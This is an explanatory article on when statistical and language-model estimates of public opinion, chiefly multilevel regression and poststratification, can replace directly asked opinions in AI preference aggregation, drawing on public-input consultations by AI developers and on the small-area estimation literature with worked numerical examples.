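# When Modeled Opinion Estimates Can Stand In for Asked Opinions in AI Preference Aggregation

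## Asking people and predicting what they would say

Preference aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one ranking, rule or decision. Elections do this, and so do consultations in which an AI developer asks the public how its systems should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats public input into AI as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn voters' conflicting preferences into a compromise. Real consultations almost never collect the complete set of preferences that textbook versions of the problem assume, because participants have limited time and the list of questions is long. Researchers therefore use statistical models and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) to estimate the missing answers. An asked opinion is an answer a person gave to the question at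 issue. A modeled opinion is a model's estimate of the answer a person or group would give, based on other data such as the person's age and region or their answers to other questions.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a public consultation run by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed rules for an AI chatbot and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals on Polis, an online consultation platform. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the removal of duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. A table with one row per participant and one column per remaining statement would have about 275,000 cells, and the 38,252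 votes cast would fill at most 14 percent of them.

To choose among the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other scores 0.45. The cutoff was about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85 percent agreement in both groups. Missing votes affect these scores because an average statement received only about 140 votes, and those voters had to represent everyone in their group who never saw it. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the resulting principles and another on Anthropic's own list, keeping everything else the same.

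### Public input at AI developers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), part of OpenAI's research program of the same name, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four chatbot responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. Researchers then drafted changes to the Spec where the rankings differed, partly by hand and partly with a model that searched for patterns in the disagreements. OpenAI adopted some of the changes without first checking the final proposals with participants. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment and that public feedback had led to many changes.

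Anthropic has since moved away from a list of principles. In January 2026 it published a long explanatory constitution for Claude, after seeking comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Its public research has meanwhile grown much larger and more general. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and about regulation. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists dozens of focus groups and a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. None of this research produced votes on which rule a chatbot should follow in a given case, and Claude users may not resemble the public.

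*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study, was more ambitious. A language model interviewed each of 746 US participants, then wrote messages on that person's behalf in a group discussion that decided how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. The model supplied arguments and concessions as well as votes.

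### Three kinds of missing answer

The simplest case is predicting the opinion of a person nobody asked when other people have answered the same question. A model can estimate how answers vary with age, region or education and use that pattern to predict the missing answers. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a standard method in opinion research, does this for each combination of traits. The predictions are accurate to the extent that people who answered resemble people with the same traits who did not. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials without the screen had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have excluded a large part of the public. Adjusting the sample for age or income cannot recover the views of those excluded.

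A question that a respondent did not see is harder to fill in. The model has more information about the person, who has voted on thirty or so other statements, but it also has to learn how answers to different statements are related, for instance whether someone who wants a chatbot to protect free speech also wants it to prioritize marginalized communities. Only people who voted on both statements provide direct evidence. If Polis had shown statements at random, about 2 percent of participants in the Anthropic consultation, or some 20 people, would have voted on both statements in any given pair. Filling a blank in the vote table also often requires being right about one participant, whereas estimates for the wider public are usually percentages, in which random mistakes about individuals cancel out. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) note in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that such tables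 are typically sparse and that platforms such as Remesh fill the blanks by inference.

When a question is new, there are no answers to learn from. OpenAI's participants had ranked responses to particular prompts, whereas the proposed changes to the Spec were general rules. For the changes that researchers drafted by hand, OpenAI had a model judge whether participants' written explanations supported a proposal, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The company acknowledged that finding out whether people really supported a change would require going back to ask them about it. A model predicting answers to a new question has to rely on the question's wording and whatever its training data suggest about the kind of people it is modeling. Nobody can check its predictions without asking people the question, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

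People may also have no settled opinion to predict. Revel and Pénigaud stress that people often lack a ready-made view and that the setting of a decision shapes the one they form. In the DeepMind experiment, even a perfect prediction of participants' starting positions would have missed how those positions changed. Participants divided the budget before and after each process, and the average change was 15.4 percentage points when they discussed it themselves and 13.9 when an agent did so for them.

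This order of difficulty has exceptions. Answers to a new question that barely rewords an old one may be easier to predict than answers to a familiar question from a group with no earlier respondents.

### What a substitute has to preserve

Different uses of modeled opinions require different kinds of accuracy. A report on public attitudes may need only an accurate population average. Judging whether a rule is acceptable to a minority requires accurate differences between groups. Choosing principles for a chatbot requires getting the winning principle or the ranking right, and an agent that argues on someone's behalf has to reproduce that person's view.

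A model can get the average exactly right and everything else wrong. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve of statement B. Suppose the parties are equal in size and a model, whose figures here are invented, makes them look more alike than they are. The last column multiplies the two parties' shares, as Huang and colleagues did with their opinion groups.

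| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A, true | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.080 |
| Statement A, modeled | 55% | 35% | 45% | 0.193 |
| Statement B, true | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 0.105 |
| Statement B, modeled | 32% | 33% | 32.5% | 0.106 |

Both modeled averages are exactly right, but the modeled gap between the parties on statement A is 20 points instead of 70. B has the higher product on the true figures, because A has almost no support among Republicans, but A wins easily on the modeled figures. If the rule had been to pick the statement with the higher average, A would have won on both sets of figures, so whether these errors change the winner depends on the rule.

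The model does no better with individuals. If it randomly assigns approvals of statement A within each party, in its estimated proportions, it will match a given person's real answer 57.5 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Even with the correct party percentages, it would match only 75 percent of the time, because the percentages don't show which Democrats disapprove.

The ranking of statements by average approval is sometimes easier to preserve than the averages themselves. A model that overstates approval of every statement by 10 points gets every average wrong but still ranks the statements in the right order.

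People may care about more than whether their opinions are predicted accurately. Participants in the DeepMind experiment generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. But on a ten-point satisfaction scale, they rated the discussion they joined themselves 7.6, the one in which an agent represented them 6.9, and a single model that took their input and decided alone 6.1. Anthis and colleagues found that participants' judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the gap between taking part and having an agent do it. The other discussants were always language models, so the result does not show how people would compare having an agent represent them with meeting real people.

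### Bias, variance and the size of an error

A cell is a set of people who share a combination of recorded traits, such as women aged 30 to 44 who have a degree and live in the same region. Suppose 60 percent of the women in this cell would agree with some statement, and a national survey includes 25 of them, drawn at random. If researchers repeated the survey many times, the share who agree would average 60 percent. The survey therefore has no bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions. Any single survey can still be far off. Variance measures how much an estimate would change from one sample to the next, and with 25 respondents it is 96 squared percentage points.

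Suppose a model pulls the estimate toward the answers of similar women in other regions, where agreement is lower. Its estimates average 55 percent, a bias of 5 points, and have a variance of 16. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 25 + 16 = 41 for the model and 0 + 96 = 96 for the survey alone. The square root of the mean squared error gives the typical size of an error, about 6.4 points for the model and 9.8 for the survey. The model's estimates are too low on average, but they tend to be closer to the truth than the survey's.

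The model's advantage disappears as the number of respondents in the cell grows. With 100 women in the survey, the variance of the survey estimate falls to 24 and its typical error to 4.9 points. If the model's performance stays the same, the two estimates are equally accurate at about 59 respondents. Modeled opinion is therefore most attractive in small groups, where a biased model is also hardest to detect.

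Anthropic's survey had a very large sample, but some of its subgroups were still small. Its margin of sampling error was 0.6 percentage points for the country and 9.1 points for Wyoming. These margins reflect only variance, not any bias from recruiting through an online panel. The Anthropic consultation on chatbot rules was much smaller. Roughly a third of its participants belonged to the smaller opinion group, so an average statement received about 50 votes from that group. If the group's true agreement with a statement was 85 percent, a random sample of that size would often show agreement anywhere from 80 to 90 percent. With 85 percent agreement in the larger group, the statement's score would then range from 0.68 to 0.77, which includes the cutoff.

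Subgroup error is the gap between the estimated and true opinion of one part of the population. In the two-party example, the estimates for statement A were off by 25 points for each party, but in opposite directions, so the errors canceled out in the average.

Calculating any of these errors requires the true figure, which researchers seldom have. Instead, they check the estimate against another measurement, called the ground truth, such as an election result or a larger survey. The ground truth may also contain error. A survey of 600 women from the cell would typically miss the true figure by 2 points, and if it drew on the same unrepresentative panel as the model's data, the comparison would not reveal a bias they share.

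### Weighting and forecasting

Survey weighting resembles modeled opinion but uses answers that people gave. If people without a degree make up 60 percent of a population but 40 percent of a sample, the pollster gives each of their answers a weight of 1.5 and each graduate's answer a weight of two-thirds. Anthropic weighted its survey this way by state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Weighting cannot supply an opinion for a group with no respondents or for a question that nobody asked. Like models that predict the wider public's views, it assumes that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same traits. MRP combines prediction and weighting in one procedure.

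A forecast predicts a future event, while a modeled opinion is an estimate of what people would answer if asked. An election forecaster has to estimate what people think now, who will vote, and who will change their mind before polling day. The vote count then shows whether the forecast was right. Modeled opinions often can't be checked this way because no one ever asks the people concerned. Election results are still useful for testing opinion models, though a bad estimate of turnout can produce the same error as a bad estimate of opinion.

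## How a statistical model estimates the opinion of a group with few answers

Poststratification, the most direct form of survey weighting, divides the population into cells, one for each combination of traits such as sex, age and state. Researchers multiply the average answer in each cell by the cell's share of the population and add up the results. This requires respondents in every cell, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of traits. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a 2008 telephone survey that asked 24,387 Americans whether they favored same-sex marriage. Sex, race or ethnicity, education, income, state and single year of age make about 2.6 million possible combinations. A large government survey included people from 929,082 of them, so at least 97 percent of these occupied cells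 had no respondent in the telephone survey.

Pollsters usually handled this problem by merging cells or by adjusting for one trait at a time. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, instead estimated the missing cell averages with a regression model and kept the population weights. They tested this on US pre-election polls by comparing the estimates with the results in each state. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, did the same with polls from 1988 and 1992, and their model outperformed those that political scientists commonly used. They used elections to check the method, but expected its main use to be estimating each state's opinion on policy issues. MRP has since become the dominant method for estimating opinion in small areas, according to Marbach (2026), in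 *Bounding MrP*.

### From survey answers to an estimate

Suppose a national survey asks whether a chatbot should follow some rule. Let yᵢ be 1 if respondent i agrees and 0 otherwise. A simple multilevel logistic regression for the answers is:

Pr(yᵢ = 1) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + β₁·womanᵢ + a(ageᵢ) + d(educationᵢ) + r(regionᵢ))

The left side is the probability that respondent i agrees. On the right, β₀ sets the overall level of agreement, and β₁ is the difference between women and men (womanᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man). The terms a, d and r are the effects of the respondent's age group, education level and region. The model adds these effects on a scale called log-odds, where 0 corresponds to 50 percent agreement. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

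The model is multilevel because the effects within each trait come from a common distribution. For age groups k:

a(k) ~ Normal(0, σₐ²)

Here σₐ is the typical size of an age effect, which the model estimates from the survey. The less answers vary with age, the smaller σₐ is and the more strongly the model pulls the age effects toward zero. It pulls hardest on age groups with few respondents. This is called partial pooling, and it is a compromise between estimating every age group separately, which is noisy, and ignoring age. Education and region effects have their own distributions, each with its own typical size.

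In the second step, the model predicts opinion in each cell. For women aged 30 to 44 who have a degree and live in one region, for example, the model's estimates might be 0.20 for the overall level, 0.10 for women, 0.15 for the age group, 0.30 for a degree and −0.35 for the region. They add up to 0.40, and logit⁻¹(0.40) is 60 percent. The survey need not include anyone from this cell, because the model estimates the age effect from all respondents aged 30 to 44, the education effect from all respondents with a degree, and so on. With age in 12 groups, the model that Gao and colleagues fitted to the telephone survey had 84 group effects, which they could use to predict opinion in all 929,082 cells.

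The third step adds up the cells. For any part of the population S, such as a region, the estimate is:

θ(S) = Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j, θⱼ is the predicted share of them who agree, and both sums run over the cells in S. Suppose 30 percent of a region's people have a degree, and the model predicts 60 percent agreement among them and 45 percent among everyone else. The regional estimate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5 percent. If half of the region's respondents had degrees, weighting the same predictions by the sample would give 52.5 percent. Weighting by population corrects for a sample whose mix of cells differs from the region's, but not for differences between respondents and non-respondents within a cell.

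This simple model also assumes that a degree changes the log-odds by the same amount in every region and age group. If women with degrees in one region hold unusual views, the model has no term to capture that. A fuller model adds a separate effect for each cell, also drawn from a common distribution, so that the cell's own answers directly affect its estimate. Government statisticians had already worked on how much weight those answers should get.

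### Weighing a group's own answers against a prediction

Agencies design surveys to be accurate for large areas, then need to use the same answers to make estimates for much smaller ones. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) gives the example of a law the US Congress passed in the early 1990s, which required poverty estimates for states, counties and school districts at least every two years. The methods for making such estimates are called small area estimation, and an "area" can also be a demographic group.

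The standard model dates from 1979 and carries the names of Robert Fay and Roger Herriot. It has two equations:

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

θᵢ = mᵢ + vᵢ

In the first, yᵢ is the average of group i's own answers, θᵢ is its true level of support, and eᵢ is sampling error, with variance Dᵢ. In the second, mᵢ is what a regression predicts from the group's traits, and vᵢ is how far the group really departs from that prediction. The departures have variance A across groups. A is the model variance and Dᵢ is the sampling variance. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, give the best estimate under this model as a weighted average:

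estimate = wᵢyᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)mᵢ, where wᵢ = A / (A + Dᵢ)

The best weight w on the group's own answers minimizes the mean squared error of the weighted average. The average's error is w·e − (1 − w)·v. Because the sampling error e and the group's departure v are independent, the mean squared error is w²D + (1 − w)²A. Raising w lets in more sampling error but captures more of the group's departure. The mean squared error is lowest where its derivative, 2wD − 2(1 − w)A, equals zero, which gives w = A/(A + D). At that weight, the mean squared error is AD/(A + D), which is less than either A or D.

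For groups with equal sampling variance, Datta and Ghosh prove that this is the best linear unbiased predictor, even if the errors are not normally distributed. "Unbiased" here means that the errors average to zero across all the groups the model describes. If a particular group's true opinion differs from its prediction, the estimate for that group is biased toward the prediction.

MRP with cell effects weights each cell's own average against the model's prediction in the same way. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, approximates the answers with a normal distribution and finds that a cell's own average gets the weight 1/(1 + δⱼ), where δⱼ = σⱼ²/(nⱼσ_θ²). Here σⱼ² is the variance of individual answers in the cell, nⱼ is the number of respondents, and σ_θ² is the variance between cells that the predictors don't explain. Since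 σⱼ²/nⱼ is the sampling variance and σ_θ² is the model variance, the weight is again A/(A + D). The estimate for a cell is therefore the model's prediction alone when the cell has no respondents, and almost exactly the cell's own average when it has thousands.

### A group with 25 answers

When a group has 25 respondents and its support for a rule is near 50 percent, the standard deviation of its average from sample to sample is 10 percentage points, so D is 100. If groups typically differ from the regression's prediction by 5 points, A is 25. The group's own answers then get a weight of 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and the prediction gets 0.8. The mean squared error is 25 × 100/125 = 20, and its square root is about 4.5 points, less than half the 10-point error from using the 25 answers alone.

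Most of that improvement comes from the prediction. Alone, it would typically be off by 5 points, and adding the 25 interviews reduces the error by only half a point. A sample from the group would need 100 respondents to be as accurate as the prediction, so the prediction counts as much as 100 interviews. The 25 real interviews are then 25 out of 125, which gives them the weight of 0.2.

Suppose the model predicts 50 percent support in some group and the true figure is 70 percent. Over repeated surveys the group's own answers average 70 percent, but the estimate averages 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 percent. The estimate varies little between surveys, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it is consistently about 16 points too low. The group's 25 answers alone would typically miss by 10 points or slightly less.

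A group that departs from its prediction by d points has a mean squared error of w²D + (1 − w)²d² with partial pooling and D without it. The two are equal when d² = D(1 + w)/(1 − w), and substituting A/(A + D) for w reduces this to:

d² = D + 2A

In the example, d² is 150 and d is 12.2, so a group more than about 12 points from its prediction is estimated better from its own 25 answers. Sampling error shrinks a little as support moves away from 50 percent, and allowing for that lowers the threshold to 11.9 points. The table uses a sampling error of 10 points throughout.

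| Group's distance from its prediction | Typical error, partial pooling | Typical error, own 25 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5 points | 4.5 | 10 |
| 10 points | 8.2 | 10 |
| 12.2 points | 10.0 | 10 |
| 20 points | 16.1 | 10 |

If departures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, only about 1.4 percent of groups are more than 12.2 points from their predictions. Partial pooling then works very well for a researcher who cares about the average error over all groups, but it works badly for about one group in 70. Datta and Ghosh trace the method's reputation to Charles Stein's 1956 proof that, with three or more averages to estimate, pulling them toward a common value can always achieve a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone. The guarantee applies to the total, so large gains for typical groups can outweigh large losses for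 unusual ones.

The losses are also hard to see. Bhadra and Polson point out that the standard model applies the same weight to every area with the same sampling variance, so it cannot distinguish an area that is truly different from one with a noisy sample. The usual measure of uncertainty has the same limitation. In the example, a 95 percent range based on the typical error of 4.5 points would extend 8.8 points on either side of the estimate. Across all groups, that range would contain the true figure 95 percent of the time, but for the group with 70 percent support, it would miss the true figure in more than 999 surveys out of 1,000.

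More interviews bring the estimate closer to the group's actual opinion. With 100 answers, the weight on the group's own average rises to 0.5 and the estimate for the 70 percent group averages 60. With 400 answers, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate averages 66. Wyoming, the least populous state, has a 9.1-point margin of error in Anthropic's national survey of 52,000 people. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If states typically differed from the model's predictions by 5 points, Wyoming's own answers would get a weight of 0.54 and the model's prediction would get the other 0.46.

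### Better predictors

Defenders of MRP can reply that a 20-point departure indicates a poor model. The relevant distance is between a group's opinion and the model's prediction for that group, and a better prediction shortens it. If the region where support is 70 percent has a history of voting for a party whose supporters like the rule, a regression that includes past votes might predict 65 percent there, and partial pooling would then give an estimate of 66 percent. Si recommends adding more predictive information to remedy excessive pooling. In *Multivariate MRP*, Goplerud and Auslen (2025) found that adding an area's earlier levels of party identification considerably improved estimates of opinion by party in the United States.

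Predictors also have a cost, because the survey has to supply an estimate of each one's effect. Datta and Ghosh give a formula for the simplest case, in which m groups have the same sampling variance D and the researcher estimates both the model variance and p regression coefficients from the data. The expected total of the squared errors is:

D × [m − (m − p − 2)B], where B = D/(A + D)

B is the ideal weight on the prediction, 0.8 in the example. Applying the formula to 50 groups with 25 answers each gives these typical errors:

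| Regression coefficients | Typical departure from the prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 3 points | 4.4 points |
| 13 | 5 points | 6.6 points |
| 13 | 3 points | 6.0 points |

With only three coefficients, the error is 5.3 points rather than the ideal 4.5, because the researcher no longer knows A and the coefficients in advance. Adding one predictor that reduces the typical departure from 5 points to 3 is clearly worthwhile, but adding ten that together achieve the same reduction makes the estimates worse than leaving all ten out. MRP gives the coefficients their own distributions, which pull weak effects toward zero. This usually reduces the error from extra predictors but can't eliminate it.

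Interactions allow the effect of one trait to depend on another, so that a degree, for example, can matter more in some states than in others. Goplerud (2020), in *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference*, reexamined a well-known study of US voting that used 18 sets of group effects, one of which had a separate effect for each of 1,020 combinations of state, ethnicity and age. The full model had thousands of parameters, and existing methods took hours to fit it once. Goplerud's approximation took minutes but understated the uncertainty, a problem that a further step partly corrected. The faster method made it possible to compare nine versions of the model by repeatedly leaving out a tenth of the data and predicting it. The most complex version predicted the left-out data no better than versions of intermediate complexity, which is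 some evidence that it was fitting noise.

Partial pooling also applies to interaction effects. A survey of 5,000 people has about five respondents for each of 1,020 combinations. If combinations typically differed by 5 points from what the rest of the model predicts, a combination's five answers would get a weight of about 0.05. An interaction therefore does little for a single small group that is unlike any other, but it can pick up a pattern that recurs in many places, such as a wider gap between young and old people in cities than elsewhere, because all those places contribute answers.

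### Structured priors

The common distribution of group effects is a prior, an assumption about the effects that the model combines with the answers. The basic version treats categories as interchangeable: people aged 76 to 80 are no more like people aged 71 to 75 than they are like 21-year-olds. With few respondents in the oldest group, the model pulls its effect toward the average of all ages. Gao and colleagues tested structured priors, which pull each category toward its neighbors. For age groups in order, one version is:

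a(k) ~ Normal(ρ·a(k − 1), σₐ²)

The number ρ controls how closely each age group's effect follows that of the next younger group. Setting ρ to 1 gives a random walk, in which the best guess for a group's effect, before looking at that group's answers, is the next younger group's effect.

They simulated a population with 51 states, 12 age groups and 4 income levels, making 2,448 cells, and knew the true opinion in each. In one scenario, support was highest among the youngest and oldest people. They drew 200 samples for each set of conditions and varied the expected share of respondents over 60 from 5 to 82 percent. With samples of 100 people, mostly older, the random walk prior reduced the bias for middle-aged groups by nearly 10 percentage points compared with the basic prior. With 1,000 people, the gain for over- and underrepresented age groups was usually a few points. Estimates for the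 whole population stayed nearly the same in most conditions, so comparing them with the national figure would not have revealed most of the improvement.

The gain depends on having many categories. In earlier runs, Gao and colleagues saw no significant difference between the priors with 3 or 6 age groups, and the benefit became clear only with 12. In the real survey on same-sex marriage, using 12 age groups, the priors gave visibly different results only for the oldest group. With 48 or 72 groups, the structured priors gave smoother and less uncertain estimates, but the researchers could not check here whether these were more accurate because they did not know the true level of support in each age group.

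They also tried a spatial version on 52 areas of Massachusetts, which pulled each area's estimate toward those of bordering areas. It reduced bias when the simulated opinions varied smoothly across the map and made almost no difference when they had no spatial pattern. Neither test included a map where a few areas differ sharply from their neighbors. That case is hard for this kind of prior because the prior pulls those areas' estimates toward neighbors with different views.

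Bhadra and Polson simulated that case. They placed 49 areas on a grid, set six of them far from their predictions and the rest exactly at theirs, and measured mean squared error as a percentage of the error from using each area's own data. The result was 66 percent for ordinary partial pooling and 69 percent for pooling toward neighbors, so using neighbors did not help. A third method, the horseshoe prior, reduced it to 42 percent. This prior assumes that most areas are very close to their predictions and a few may be extremely far away. The model therefore leaves an area close to its own average when its data clearly conflict with its prediction, and pulls the others strongly toward their predictions.

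The horseshoe did worse than the alternatives in the other two simulations. When departures varied smoothly over the map, its error was 35 percent of the baseline, compared with 28 percent for pooling toward neighbors and 31 percent for ordinary pooling. When every area departed somewhat from its prediction, as the standard model assumes, its error was 43 percent, compared with 38 percent for ordinary pooling. The horseshoe also has no information about how far an area departs from its prediction if the area has no data. Bhadra and Polson predicted lip cancer rates in each of 56 Scottish districts from the other districts, and the mean squared error was 0.42 with pooling toward neighbors, 0.67 with ordinary pooling and 0.83 with the horseshoe.

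Small opinion groups are difficult for any such method. The six exceptional areas in the simulation were between 2.5 and 11 sampling standard deviations from their predictions, but the group with 70 percent support and 25 answers is only 2 away. In the running example, ordinary sampling error and ordinary departures would put about 7 percent of all groups' averages at least 20 points from their predictions. That would be around 37 of 500 groups, and their answers would not show which of them, if any, held truly unusual views. A prior that let all of them keep their own averages would lose some of the accuracy that pooling was meant to provide.

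A simpler compromise limits how far pooling can move a group's estimate. In 1971 Efron and Morris noted that the usual estimate performs badly when the true value is far from the prediction, and proposed rules between that estimate and the group's own average that still do well when the model is right. If such a rule kept every estimate within 10 points of the group's own average, the estimate for the 70 percent group would average about 61 instead of 54. Estimates for typical groups would be slightly noisier. The choice of limit depends on how much accuracy for typical groups a researcher is willing to give up to protect unusual ones, which cannot be determined from the survey data.

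### The population table

Every predictor that varies within an area also has to appear in the table of population counts. For example, MRP may require the number of women aged 30 to 44 with a degree in a region, which can't be calculated from separate totals for women, that age group and graduates. Marbach notes that privacy rules usually limit published tables for small areas to combinations of a few traits. Censuses also rarely record the strongest predictors of opinion, such as party identification.

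Suppose half of a region's people are young and half have a degree, but no table shows how many of the young have one. If predicted support is 70 percent among young graduates, 40 among older graduates, 40 among young people without a degree and 50 among older people without one, the regional estimate could be anything from 40 percent (if no young person has a degree) to 60 percent (if every young person does). If the predictions were instead 70, 55, 55 and 40, the estimate would be 55 percent however many young people had degrees, because a degree adds 15 points at any age. The missing table therefore matters when the model includes interactions, such as a degree having a different effect at different ages, and these interactions also help the model describe unusual groups.

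Researchers usually fill in the table by assumption. Some treat the traits as independent within each area, which would give 50 percent in the first case. Others take the relationship between traits from a national survey and assume that it holds everywhere. According to Marbach, political scientists ignore the uncertainty this adds, so the error ranges they report are too narrow. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that estimated counts generally make the results more variable and require a large reference survey with people in most cells. Leaving the trait out of the table can be worse. In simulations in *Embedded Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022), ordinary MRP without population counts for one relevant trait was heavily biased for subgroups defined partly by that trait, and its error ranges almost never contained the true figure. Its estimates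 for subgroups defined only by the other traits were about as good as those from the more elaborate method.

Marbach proposes calculating the lowest and highest estimates that the published tables allow, as in the 40-to-60 example. For a set of Swiss referendums, these ranges were narrow enough to separate areas with higher support from areas with lower support. Often, every point in the range was more accurate than the estimate from MRP using only the census's complete table, so the additional predictors were worth including there even without a complete table that covered them.

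## How accurate such estimates have been for states, districts and counties

Researchers test MRP on survey questions that tens of thousands of people have answered, so that the average answer in each state or district can serve as ground truth. They give the model a small part of the data and compare its estimates with those averages. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, did this for US states, using data on the 1988 presidential election and more than 100 surveys on gay rights. They compared MRP with the simplest alternative, averaging the answers of each state's respondents. With very large samples, the two methods did about equally well. As the samples shrank, the state averages quickly became unreliable, while the MRP estimates barely got worse. Lax and Phillips concluded that a national sample of about 1,400 people, the size of an ordinary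 poll, could give respectable estimates of state opinion.

Archives hold thousands of national polls of that size, so the result suggested that opinion could be estimated on a wide range of issues. But the evidence came from only two questions, same-sex marriage and presidential voting, and states differ widely and predictably on both.

### Districts and referendums

Warshaw and Rodden (2010), in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion?*, combined three US surveys to get between 70,000 and 110,000 answers to each of six policy questions. They repeatedly set aside about three-quarters of the answers as ground truth and drew smaller samples from the rest. On same-sex marriage, MRP with a national sample of 2,500 had a smaller average error across congressional districts than averaging each district's answers from a sample of 30,000. MRP cut the error roughly in half in districts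 with fewer than 10 respondents, while the two methods were about equally accurate in districts with more than 120.

They also compared estimates with actual votes, using district results from five states' referendums on banning same-sex marriage in their constitutions. The survey had about 17,000 respondents nationwide, or roughly nine per state senate district. MRP's estimates for these districts were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the district averages. Their correlation with the results was 0.73, compared with 0.53. (A correlation of 1 means the estimates and results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) For the larger congressional districts, the average errors were 5.6 points for MRP and 6.8 for the district averages. The survey asked all adults about state laws permitting same-sex marriage, while voters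 decided on constitutional amendments prohibiting it, so some of the remaining error is not due to the model.

MRP did less well against another simple substitute, the district's vote for president. On the minimum wage and privatizing Social Security, the presidential vote tracked district opinion slightly better than MRP did, except when MRP used samples of 30,000. On the other four issues, MRP was clearly better.

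### Eighty-nine questions instead of a few

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested the method on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 people. They treated each question's respondents as the whole population, drew 200 samples of 1,500 from them and ran the same model on every sample. The model used each person's age, education, gender and race, along with each state's Republican share of the presidential vote and its percentage of evangelical Protestants and Mormons.

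The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across the 89 questions, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.50 for 33 of them. The errors were also large compared with the real differences between states. On nearly half the questions, the average error was more than three-quarters of the standard deviation of true state opinion. If state opinions are normally distributed, using the average of all the states as the estimate for each one would give an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations. On many questions, then, a user of MRP would have learned little about any particular state.

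The ground truth in this test was noisy for small states. In a national sample of 30,000, for example, Vermont might have 95 respondents, and an average of 95 answers typically misses the state's true opinion by about 5 points. No model can predict this random error, so the test probably understates MRP's accuracy somewhat. State averages tended to do even worse on the questions where MRP did badly, so the results don't favor going back to them. Raising the sample from 1,500 to 3,000 made hardly any difference, but a sample of 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75.

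### Area-level predictors

Two features of a question accounted for most of the variation in performance. One was how well the state-level predictors explained true state opinion. The predictors matter because about half the states have fewer than 20 respondents in a national sample of 1,500. Partial pooling gives little weight to so few answers, so differences between the state estimates come almost entirely from the predictors.

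Same-sex marriage meets this condition, because religion and presidential voting explain much of the variation in support between states. Across 13 questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, these two state predictors explained an average of 63 percent of the variation in state opinion, and the average correlation between estimates and true opinion was 0.81. For the other 76 questions, the figures were 31 percent and 0.51. Privatizing Social Security is one of the questions on which the predictors explain less of the variation. Warshaw and Rodden noted that their predictors suited social issues, and that Social Security called for others related to business and finance. Such predictors are not easy to find. Buttice and Highton tried income, unemployment and poverty rates and got only some improvement.

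Individual traits such as age and education mattered little when estimating opinion in a place. In Warshaw and Rodden's tests, a model with only geographic predictors was almost as good for most issues as one that also included individual traits. Even a large gap between groups can produce only a small difference between places. If graduates are 20 points more likely than other people to support a policy, and 40 percent of adults in one state and 30 percent in another have degrees, education accounts for a difference of only 2 points between the states. But a model must include individual traits when a researcher wants the opinion of a group defined by them, such as graduates or young people.

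### Differences between areas

The other feature was how much opinion differs between states relative to differences within them. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between states. It is 0 if every state has the same average and 1 if everyone within each state agrees. Buttice and Highton give the example of a country evenly split on a policy. Even a modest survey can tell many states apart if support ranges from 20 percent in one state to 80 percent in another, but an ordinary poll cannot rank the states if support ranges only from 49 to 51 percent.

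Real questions fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.024 for the questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cells and 0.009 for the others. On an evenly split question, this means a standard deviation between states of about 8 points for the first group and 5 for the second. Abortion therefore meets the condition fairly well. A question such as whether chatbots should make jokes would probably fail it, because there is little reason to expect Texans to disagree with Vermonters more than with each other.

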